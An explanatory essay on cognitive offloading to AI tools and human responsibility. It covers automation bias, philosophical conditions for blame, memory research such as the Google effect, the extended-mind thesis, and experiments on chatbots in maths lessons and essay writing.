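# Cognitive offloading to AI tools and whether people can remain responsible for decisions

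## What is handed to a tool, and what responsibility requires

Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an outside tool to reduce the mental work a task demands. Most later work cites the definition in *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), which gives everyday examples such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Shopping lists, pocket calculators and satellite navigation are also used this way.

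AI tools have widened the range of mental work that people can hand over. The best known are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own. People use notebooks to remember things and calculators to do sums, but TIME (2026) observed that they can now also have AI summarise and analyse information, and make decisions. "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours," Risko told the magazine. Much of the public worry concerns what this does to people's minds. People also worry about who made a decision, and who is responsible if it turns out wrong, when a machine supplied the answer and a person passed it on.

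### One loan in three stages

Imagine a loan officer at a bank. A baker asks her for 20,000 euros to buy an oven.

At first the officer hands over only recording to the bank's software, which stores the file of accounts, bank statements and old debts. She reads the file, weighs it and decides herself.

Some years later the bank buys a program that turns the file into a risk score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default. The software now does processing as well. The officer considers both the score and the file, then decides. This is decision support, in which a system advises and a person formally makes the decision.

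Later still, the program compares the score with a cut-off, writes the refusal letter and puts it on the officer's screen for her to sign. The bank now seems to have handed over the decision itself. The officer's name is on the letter, but her contribution could be anything from a careful review to a click.

The stages overlap. Somebody at the bank chose which fields the file contains, and there may be no field for the baker's loyal customers. Somebody also chose the cut-off, which settled thousands of cases before the applicants walked in. So recording involves some deciding, and processing involves a good deal of it. The stages still differ in what the officer can recover afterwards. She can look up a figure she has forgotten, but if she never weighed the figures, she has no judgement of her own to go back to.

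### Why people hand work over

Risko and Gilbert proposed a framework built on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how well one knows something or how likely one is to get it right. Roughly, people weigh effort against expected accuracy, and their opinion of their own ability influences the choice. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) turned the idea into a small computational model of memory. In the model, keeping something in mind uses scarce capacity, setting a reminder takes a small physical action, and the best strategy weighs both against the value of remembering.

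The same arithmetic applies to the loan officer, here with invented numbers. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points to her, reading the file takes 8 points of effort, and glancing at the score takes 1. She believes that she and the score are each right 80% of the time. She therefore expects 80 − 8 = 72 points from reading the file and 80 − 1 = 79 from trusting the score, so she trusts the score. But suppose she is actually right 92% of the time about bakers, whom she has dealt with for twenty years. Reading a baker's file would then have earned her 92 − 8 = 84 points on average. Her rule was sensible, but she made the wrong choice because she underrated herself. An officer who overrates herself makes the opposite mistake and reads files when she would do better to trust the score.

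Some experimental evidence suggests that people's view of what they are doing affects how much they hand to a tool, perhaps more than rewards do. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw a note on how much help they had asked for and what that implied for their skills. The note roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and it improved their results on a later test without the assistant. Offering extra points for using less help had no detectable effect on either outcome. This is one online experiment on fractions, and a different reward might have worked.

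Offloading saves the officer the effort of reading the file, but she can easily overlook the loss of her future skill and the harm to the baker, who bears most of the damage from a wrong refusal. If she considers only the effects on herself, she will offload more than he would want her to.

### Three ways of doing worse

Complaints about offloading tend to conflate three effects. The officer may do worse today because she follows a wrong score. She may also do worse next year when the system is down, because she has got out of the habit of reading files closely. This is a fall in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the tool. It is deskilling if she has lost a skill through lack of practice. The third effect is failing to acquire the skill in the first place, as with her new colleague, who has worked with scores since his first day and never learnt to read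 a file.

Discussions of deskilling often cover both veterans and novices, as Maier and colleagues do, but the term is clearer if it applies only to veterans. The three effects also require different evidence. To find out whether people follow bad advice, researchers have to give them some. To study deskilling, they need to compare the same people before and after they use the tool, and to study failure to learn, they need to compare learners with and without it. A score that was never wrong would remove the first problem but not the other two, because correct help takes away practice just as much as incorrect help does.

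Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, think the danger to skills is real, because people need practice to build a skill and keep it from fading, and a tool can take over that practice. They are more hopeful about basic cognitive abilities, the general capacities that skills draw on, such as selective attention and working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time). Their main argument comes from research on cognitive training, which has generally improved people's performance on the tasks they trained on but not their broader abilities. If these abilities are so hard to improve, they may also be hard to weaken.

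That inference is a little shaky, because an ability can be hard to improve but easy to damage, as eyesight is. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to shift basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether many years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could do the same. They also stress that much depends on how people use the tool. An officer who writes down her own estimate before she opens the score still gets practice. Long-term evidence is thin in any case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes work on AI use and critical thinking as nascent.

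The effects can reinforce each other. An officer who can no longer read a file is less able to notice that the score is wrong.

### Automation bias

Even officers who can read a file may fail to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result.

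An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, the program doesn't flag a forged invoice in the baker's accounts, and the officer, who would have spotted it when she worked on paper, approves the loan. A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong automated advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. The officer makes this error if she refuses the baker a loan because the program confused him with a namesake who went bankrupt, even though the bank statements in the file show fifteen years of punctual repayments.

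An officer who goes along with a program may never have looked at the statements, or she may have looked and decided that the computer must know better. Skitka designed several studies to tell these two explanations apart, and the difference matters for blame as well as for psychology. An officer who never opened the file neglected her job, while one who read it and deferred did part of her job and then distrusted her own conclusion. That may be more forgivable if her employer has spent years telling her how good the program is.

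Some wrong refusals involve no bias. If the file contained no evidence against the score, and the score is usually reliable, she weighed the evidence properly and had bad luck. People can also fail in the opposite way, through under-reliance, when they reject or discount automated advice that is right. She would do this if she dismissed a sound warning because the baker was charming.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. According to Bengio and colleagues, its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The researchers Shaw and Nave call the extreme case cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

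A recent article on clinical practice, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes both errors as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the professional's judgement to the system. This description does not distinguish giving up judgement from giving up responsibility. The officer who follows a bad score has stopped using her judgement, but whether she has also stopped being responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

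### Four senses of "responsible"

The officer is causally responsible for the refusal if her signature helped bring it about. The programmer whose code confused two customers is also causally responsible, and in this limited sense the program is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from moral responsibility, which depends on whether a person is related to her actions and their consequences in a way that makes praise or blame appropriate. A person is liable if the law requires her to pay for a harm or put it right, or punishes her for it. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision to others and bear the consequences.

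A person or institution can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The bank may owe the baker compensation even though nobody there did anything blameworthy. The officer may have to account to her manager for a refusal she couldn't have known was mistaken. Feeling responsible is a poor guide to the other kinds, because a careless person may feel less guilt than a conscientious person who made an honest error. None of these kinds of responsibility ensures that the officer can catch an error. That depends on her skill, time and information, and the bank can't give her that ability by writing "the officer remains responsible" into her contract.

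### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what she did if and only if she had control over it and knew enough about it. On one standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls partial, control means that she could have done otherwise. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. Some philosophers, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, treat knowledge as a part of control. Separating the two is helpful in the loan officer's case because she loses them at different points.

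While the software only records, she meets both conditions. She can say yes or no, and she has read what there is to read.

Once the software computes a score, the loan officer has as much control as before, since no rule obliges her to follow it, but she knows less. She still knows that she is refusing a loan and what a refusal can do to a bakery, but she may have no idea what the score is based on. Whether that excuses her depends on how exact her foresight has to be, and philosophers disagree about this. Some require her to have foreseen the kind of harm that followed, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. Any officer who knows that scores are sometimes wrong meets the more lenient requirement.

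When the software drafts the refusal, her control is also in doubt. She can in principle decline to sign, but suppose the bank allows ninety seconds for each letter and requires a manager's approval for every exception. She cannot read fifteen years of bank statements in ninety seconds, so she has less knowledge as well as less control. If she believes that refusing to sign is not a real option, she also lacks awareness of alternatives. The philosopher Neil Levy treats that awareness as necessary for blame. Carolina Sartorio holds that it is not necessary, provided the belief did not interfere with the person's own deliberation.

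But ignorance is not always an excuse. Suppose the bank had offered an afternoon course on how the score works, and she skipped it. Holly Smith calls such a lapse a "benighting act", something a person does or fails to do that leaves her ignorant later. Most philosophers accept that blame for the lapse can extend to what she then does in ignorance.

Michael Zimmerman and others argue from this that if the officer is to blame for the refusal only because she is to blame for skipping the course, she must have known when she skipped it that this was wrong and would leave her without the knowledge she needed. If she skipped it without thinking, the blame must trace back to an earlier lapse, which has to meet the same condition. People presumably seldom lapse this knowingly, so much ordinary blame would be unjustified.

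Their opponents reply that people can know something without thinking about it at the time. An officer who would agree, if asked, that scores can be wrong still knows it when she is busy and thinking about something else. Otherwise people could avoid blame by taking care not to think. That reply is hard to reject when someone's job is to approve things. But it shows only that she knew scores can be wrong in general, which gave her no way to tell that the baker's score was wrong.

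If none of the officer, the programmers and the managers meets the two conditions, then a machine has harmed the baker and no person is responsible for the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026), a theoretical paper without new data, distinguishes carrying out a step from setting the goal and criteria and making the final judgement. The distinction fits the officer's position well. She can leave all the calculating to a machine and still set the goal and criteria and make the final judgement. She can also do much of the work herself while accepting the machine's framing of the problem and its standard of success. Her signature gives the baker a name to complain to and may give a court somebody to question, but it looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether she made the decision.

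## Search engines, reminders and memory

People have worried since at least Plato's time that outside aids weaken the mind. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers King Thamus writing as a remedy for forgetting. Thamus replies that writing will make people more forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of exercising their memories. He adds that they will seem wise without being so.

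Psychologists have since tested both complaints on people who use computers, though mostly the first.

### The "Google effect"

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in the journal *Science*. The first tested what people think of when they don't know something. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to indicate the colour. People tend to respond more slowly when a word is already on their mind, because it distracts them. After hard questions, participants were especially slow on words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

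The other three experiments tested memory. In the second, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The researchers told half of them that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would erase them. Those who expected erasure recalled more statements later. In the third experiment, a message after each statement told participants whether the computer had saved or erased it, and they recognised the erased statements best. In the fourth, the computer filed every statement in one of six folders with names like FACTS and DATA, and participants recalled the folder more often than the statement. That comparison favours the folders because participants had to produce the statements from scratch, whereas the question about the folder reminded them of the statement and had only six possible answers.

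None of this involved the internet. The Psychologist, a publication of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends.

The best-known attempt to replicate the work was part of the Social Sciences Replication Project, in which Camerer and colleagues (2018) retested 21 findings for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. When a paper contained several experiments, they retested the first one that had reported a significant effect. They therefore retested the colour-naming task from Sparrow's paper, but not its three experiments on saving. The effect did not appear in the first round of 104 people or in the full sample of 234. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a p-value of 0.45 for the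 full sample, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time.

Sparrow objected that the replicators had shown each word several times, used outdated computer terms and changed a memory task that participants did alongside the colour naming. Guido Hesselmann addressed these objections in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) by using current words such as "WhatsApp", showing each only once and restoring the original memory task. In his main analysis of 89 people, the data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, so the first experiment's result looks like a false positive.

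Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) say in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that they cite Sparrow's paper "as lineage rather than evidence". That seems too harsh on the experiments on saving, which the project never tested. *Reduced relational and item specific processing* (2025) describes an experiment similar to Sparrow's second. Half the participants knew they would not have access to a list during the test, and the other half trusted that they would. The second group remembered less of the list.

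*Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, covering 30,889 people, and reported a moderate average effect. But the comparisons included brain measurements, smartphone use, and people's confidence in their own minds, so the average doesn't measure forgetting. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and the top figure is far larger than most psychologists would expect from any memory experiment. One group of studies, relevant to Thamus's second complaint, linked internet searching to higher confidence in one's own memory and intelligence, by about 0.9 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.6.

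### What people gain by saving

Forgetting what a computer has stored can be useful. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015), participants studied two files of words, one after the other. People who saved the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second. Scientific American reported that the advantage disappeared when saving was demonstrably unreliable, or when the first file held only two words and so left little to forget. Both limits fit the idea that people stop keeping the first list in mind once they trust the computer to store it.

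Later experiments have supported this. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) extended the benefit to other demanding tasks. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* found that saving improved memory for new material in all three of its experiments and, in the last, worsened memory for the words that people had saved.

The memory loss from offloading can be small. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied a pattern from a model that some could look at freely and others only after a wait. Those who could look freely did so more often and finished each pattern in 49 seconds instead of 55, but they scored 10.55 instead of 10.93 on a later test of which items they had seen. Many people would accept slightly worse memory for that gain in speed. Offloading does more harm when the stored information becomes unavailable. *The benefits and potential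 costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, a review, concludes that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

Saving information on a device sometimes seems to weaken memory without helping in other ways. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), in *Digital amnesia*, ran seven experiments in which students looked at works of art and took screenshots of some of them. In every experiment the students remembered the screenshotted works less well, and the researchers found no consistent benefit elsewhere. The last experiment tested whether students were deliberately relying on their phones to remember. Some expected a test that day and others expected one a month later, and the researchers promised both groups a chance to review their screenshots first. If the students were relying on their phones deliberately, those expecting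 the later test should have forgotten more. In both groups, memory for the screenshotted works was worse by about the same amount, six or seven percentage points. Fabrizio and colleagues suspect that taking a screenshot makes people stop paying attention, whether or not they mean to rely on it. None of the students saw their screenshots again, so the result applies to screenshots that people don't revisit.

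### Too many reminders

People show some judgment about what to offload. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants could save word pairs on a computer and tended to save the hardest ones.

People often misjudge how much help they need. Sam Gilbert, the psychologist who proposed the value-based model of offloading, has studied this with a task in which participants drag circles off a screen and must remember to send certain circles to particular edges. They can set a reminder by moving a circle towards its edge at the start. In one version, they choose between using their own memory for 10 points a circle and using reminders for fewer points. Suppose someone remembers 60% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders. She would average 6 points a circle from memory, so she should use reminders only if they are worth more than 6 points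 a circle. People commonly choose reminders even when they would score more from memory.

*Get the unbalance right* (2026), which summarises this research, notes that offloading usually improves immediate performance, but that people do it more than necessary, and more still if the experimenter allowed it earlier. Confidence is part of the explanation. According to *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, people who trust their memories less set more reminders, even though confidence in one's memory has little relation to how good it is. Younger children may instead offload too little. In *Cognitive offloading bias in primary and secondary school students* (2025), primary pupils relied too much on memory in a word-pair task, while secondary pupils relied too much on reminders.

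"Too much" here means more than would earn the most points. A participant who gives up a point to avoid the strain of remembering hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Still, *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) found that offloading helped more when experimenters imposed it than when participants chose it. Poor choices could explain the difference, but so could the fact that people with a choice don't always use the tool.

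### Satellite navigation and calculators

Reminders and saved files store what a person put into them. People also offload some of their thinking to navigation systems and calculators, so these are more like AI tools.

Drivers with satellite navigation find their way more efficiently at first, but on later attempts without it they are slower than drivers who never had it, as Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) recount in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*. These drivers never learnt the route because the device drew their attention away from it, which is different from losing a skill they already had. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) did find evidence of decline. People who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and heavier use went with a steeper decline over three years. This is worrying, but the evidence is limited. The follow-up included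 only 13 people, and nobody assigned them to use the device or go without it, so something else about the heavier users could explain the difference.

Calculators have a much larger and better record. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools, and Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54. Margondai and colleagues summarise both as showing that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. That is broadly right, but Hembree and Dessart found an exception in the fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington found clear gains when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, although she found no harm. These tests matter most for concerns about unaided performance, and "no harm" summarises them more accurately than "improvement".

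Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding counts against the idea that digital devices generally harm cognition. But cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using their devices, and technology use includes much besides offloading.

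### Otto's notebook

All of this research treats the tool as outside the mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Inga, who wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too.

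Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. The only difference is that the entry is outside his skull, which they think is no reason to treat it differently. On this view, the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and if he loses it, he loses some of his beliefs.

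Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a notebook can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. Clark and Chalmers did not want to count every handy object as part of the mind either, and they listed features that make Otto's notebook special. It is constantly and easily available to him, he automatically trusts what is written in it, and each entry is there because he accepted it at some earlier time.

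A chatbot on a phone is nearly always available, but it can give a different answer to the same question tomorrow. Its user therefore can't count on getting a particular answer the way Otto can count on finding a particular address in his notebook.

The condition of automatic trust has the odd result that the less a user scrutinises a chatbot, the stronger the case for calling it part of her mind. A careless user who checks nothing meets the condition. Margondai and colleagues argue that a person who uses a chatbot well checks its answers, and so consults it as she would an adviser. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that language models of the time mostly expressed 80 to 100% confidence whether they were right or wrong, so there is good reason to check.

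Earlier endorsement is the hardest condition for a chatbot to meet. Otto wrote down the address because he had accepted it, but nobody has yet accepted a paragraph that a chatbot has just composed. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief needs this kind of history. If it doesn't, a user might already believe the chatbot's answers to thousands of questions she has never thought about, as long as she would trust them, and that is hard to accept.

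Some systems fall between Otto's notebook and a chatbot. Margondai and colleagues note that Clark, with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes, sees a similarity between the extended mind and language models that look up stored documents before they answer. If the documents are the user's own notes and the system quotes them exactly, it works much like Otto's notebook. Once it paraphrases them or fills gaps, it produces sentences she has never endorsed. If Otto copied the address wrongly, the mistake is his, much as a slip of memory would be. But a chatbot's false sentence only becomes the user's mistake when she accepts it, so her responsibility depends on what she did at that moment.

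### From older tools to AI

The older evidence suggests that people will probably remember less of an answer if they expect to be able to ask an AI tool for it again. It also suggests that they will do badly if the tool fails without warning, and that they will misjudge when they need help.

The calculator studies are less reassuring than they first appear. Calculators almost never get a sum wrong, so the results give little evidence about whether students would notice an error. Schools also kept teaching arithmetic by hand, whereas students who ask a chatbot for a finished essay can skip all the practice the essay was meant to give them. Margondai and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in this way from earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

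Forgetting a fact does little damage if one remembers where to find it, as with Sparrow's folders. A search engine or a filing cabinet usually lets one return to the source, but an answer that a chatbot composed may have no source except the chatbot, and asking it again is not an independent check.

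## Schoolwork and writing with a chatbot

An accountant can use a correct answer from a chatbot as it is, but nobody needs the answers to homework, which teachers set for practice.

The main worry about schoolwork is that students will fail to acquire skills, rather than lose skills they already have. The best way to test this is to give a chatbot to a randomly chosen group of students, take it away, and compare how they and the other students do without it. Researchers have run several such experiments, though some of the most quoted studies used weaker methods.

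### An experiment in maths lessons

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

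Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had hidden instructions to give hints rather than answers. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot, which together produce these marks out of 100:

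| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students given GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower on the exam, a difference of 5.4 marks out of 100. Students given GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice, with no detectable difference on the exam.

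GPT Base also often gave wrong answers. When the researchers asked it the students' most common question ("What is the answer?") ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly in the exam because they had learnt wrong methods from it. If so, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot got wrong.

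The chatbot's mistakes hurt students' scores during practice. Students with GPT Base beat the control group by about 36 marks on problems that it always got right, but scored about 9 marks lower than the control group on problems where it always made an error of logic. The exam showed no comparable pattern, so Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a "crutch". This is plausible, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the estimated exam loss on problems that the chatbot always got right was 3.5 marks, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

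If the crutch explanation is right, more accurate chatbots may make the problem worse, because students have less reason to check an answer that is nearly always correct.

The students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learnt less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, even high achievers were too optimistic. A student who doesn't know she lacks a skill has no particular reason to be careful when she later has to rely on it.

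The experiment has limits, and *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes some of them. It covered one subject at one school in autumn 2023, when chatbots were still new. The exam came straight after the practice, so it couldn't measure what students remembered a month later. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the right answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

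### Giving up sooner

In the preprint *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied adults and also counted how often they gave up. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058.

In the first experiment, people worked through twelve fraction problems. Some had an assistant in a sidebar, running on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to work on three more problems without help. They could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and mistakes carried no penalty, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

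People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of the problems, 20% compared with 11%.

Those gaps are probably too large because, as the researchers acknowledge, their screening removed many of the weakest people from the group that worked alone but not from the group with the assistant. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, in order to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant.

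The second experiment corrected this by screening people on three easy problems before anyone saw the assistant. Both gaps shrank. People who had used the assistant answered 71% correctly, against 77% for those who had not, a difference still unlikely to be due to chance. They skipped 10%, against 7%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People who had used the assistant answered 76% correctly, against 89%, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

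All three experiments found a loss of accuracy, while the evidence on giving up is less consistent. It is also unclear how much of the loss was harm from using the assistant, because the people without one had just practised on a dozen similar problems (five in the reading experiment), and practice helps. People who had spent those ten minutes resting might have done no better than the people with the assistant.

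Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. Alternatively, participants may simply have been annoyed at losing their helper. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to allow for this by also taking a sidebar away from the other group, but it held only three solutions those participants had already seen, so few of them are likely to have minded. The researchers didn't test participants again the next day, so the effect might have worn off by then.

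The second experiment also asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they mainly got answers from it, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't establish that hints are harmless.

However, the researchers didn't decide who would ask for hints, so the people who asked may have been better at fractions or keener from the start. Some people had the assistant but said they didn't use it. They had practised alone, like the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. They were presumably better or keener to begin with, although the groups' scores on the three easy problems had not differed significantly.

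Not every experiment has found harm. In the fraction experiment discussed earlier, Maier and colleagues also compared people who had an ordinary assistant with people who had none. On the later test, those with the assistant scored 62% and those without it scored 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either substantial harm or a modest benefit. The difference was probably small partly because the assistant gave complete answers only on request, and fewer than 40% of the people who had it ever asked for one.

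### Ten years of online maths

These experiments lasted between 15 minutes and a school term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of ordinary use over several years. It analyses 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online platform where millions of American students practise maths.

The records don't show whether a student used a chatbot, so the researchers had to infer it by comparing two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem about trains or mixtures into a chatbot in seconds, but it is much harder to do that with a graph problem, where she has to read a plot and move things around on the screen. A weaker year group, a new curriculum or many other things could have changed how long students spend on maths over ten years, but most of them should affect both kinds of problem. If students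 speed up only on word problems, and only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots are the most likely explanation.

Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots unsupervised.

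The researchers then looked at 12.2 million response times from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to maths courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Those at home became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while those under supervision did not speed up. Chatbot use is probably the best explanation, because students who had become quicker readers would have sped up in both places.

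The evidence that students also learnt less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions in the supervised tests. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems. A student who used to get 60% of word problems right would now get about 53% right if the odds fell by that much. The plausible range for the fall is 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

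Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could produce a fall in one setting and a rise in the other, but two causes together could also do so. Suppose students had become worse at reading long questions, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. Their supervised scores on word problems would fall, and using chatbots would hide the fall at home. The researchers found no such decline before ChatGPT appeared, which counts against this explanation, but their test data go back only to the middle of 2020.

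The students who took the tests were also not the same group as those whose study time fell, so, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can check whether students who spent less time studying forgot more. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS, and FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. I would put more weight on the study as evidence of how students now do their homework than as a measurement of how this affects their learning.

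### Brain recordings of essay writers

The most famous study of chatbots and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint from the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. Each person wrote three essays over several months.

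The researchers measured connectivity, which is roughly how closely the activity in different parts of the brain is linked. It was highest in people who wrote without help and lowest in people who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users tended to feel less strongly that the essay was their own.

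The failure to quote is more interesting than the brain recordings, which journalists mostly wrote about. People who do less of the writing will probably show less of the brain activity that goes with writing. That doesn't show that the chatbot has weakened their brains, just as a cyclist's slower heartbeat on an electric bicycle doesn't show that the motor has weakened the heart. A student who can't quote her own essay has a more practical problem. She is accountable for its claims, since her teacher can ask her to defend them, but she may not know what they are.

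The preprint's suggestion of a lasting effect, which it calls "cognitive debt", depends on a fourth session that only 18 people attended. Nine people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and nine who had written without help used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided throughout. But this was their first unaided essay in the study, while the comparison group had already practised writing that way. With only nine people in a group, one or two unusual participants can also shift the average a lot.

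Stankovic, Hirche and colleagues published a comment criticising the preprint's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. Kosmyna and colleagues had themselves asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people stupid or rots their brains.

### Surveys of people who use AI

For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom. Those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. The correlation was −0.68, which is unusually strong for a survey, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

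The critical-thinking questions in Gerlich's published questionnaire ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they evaluate their sources or reflect on their own biases. People who think poorly but rate their thinking highly would therefore score well. Accounts of the study disagree about whether it tested critical thinking or relied on self-ratings, understandably, because Gerlich names both an established test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, and self-report measures in the paper.

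Gerlich also used mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether one thing might affect another through a third. He proposed that AI use leads to cognitive offloading, which in turn weakens critical thinking. AI use had a correlation of 0.72 with offloading, and offloading had a correlation of −0.75 with critical thinking. If AI use were related to critical thinking only through offloading, the correlation between them should be 0.72 × −0.75 = −0.54. The actual correlation was a bit stronger, at −0.68, so on this account offloading explains most of the relationship.

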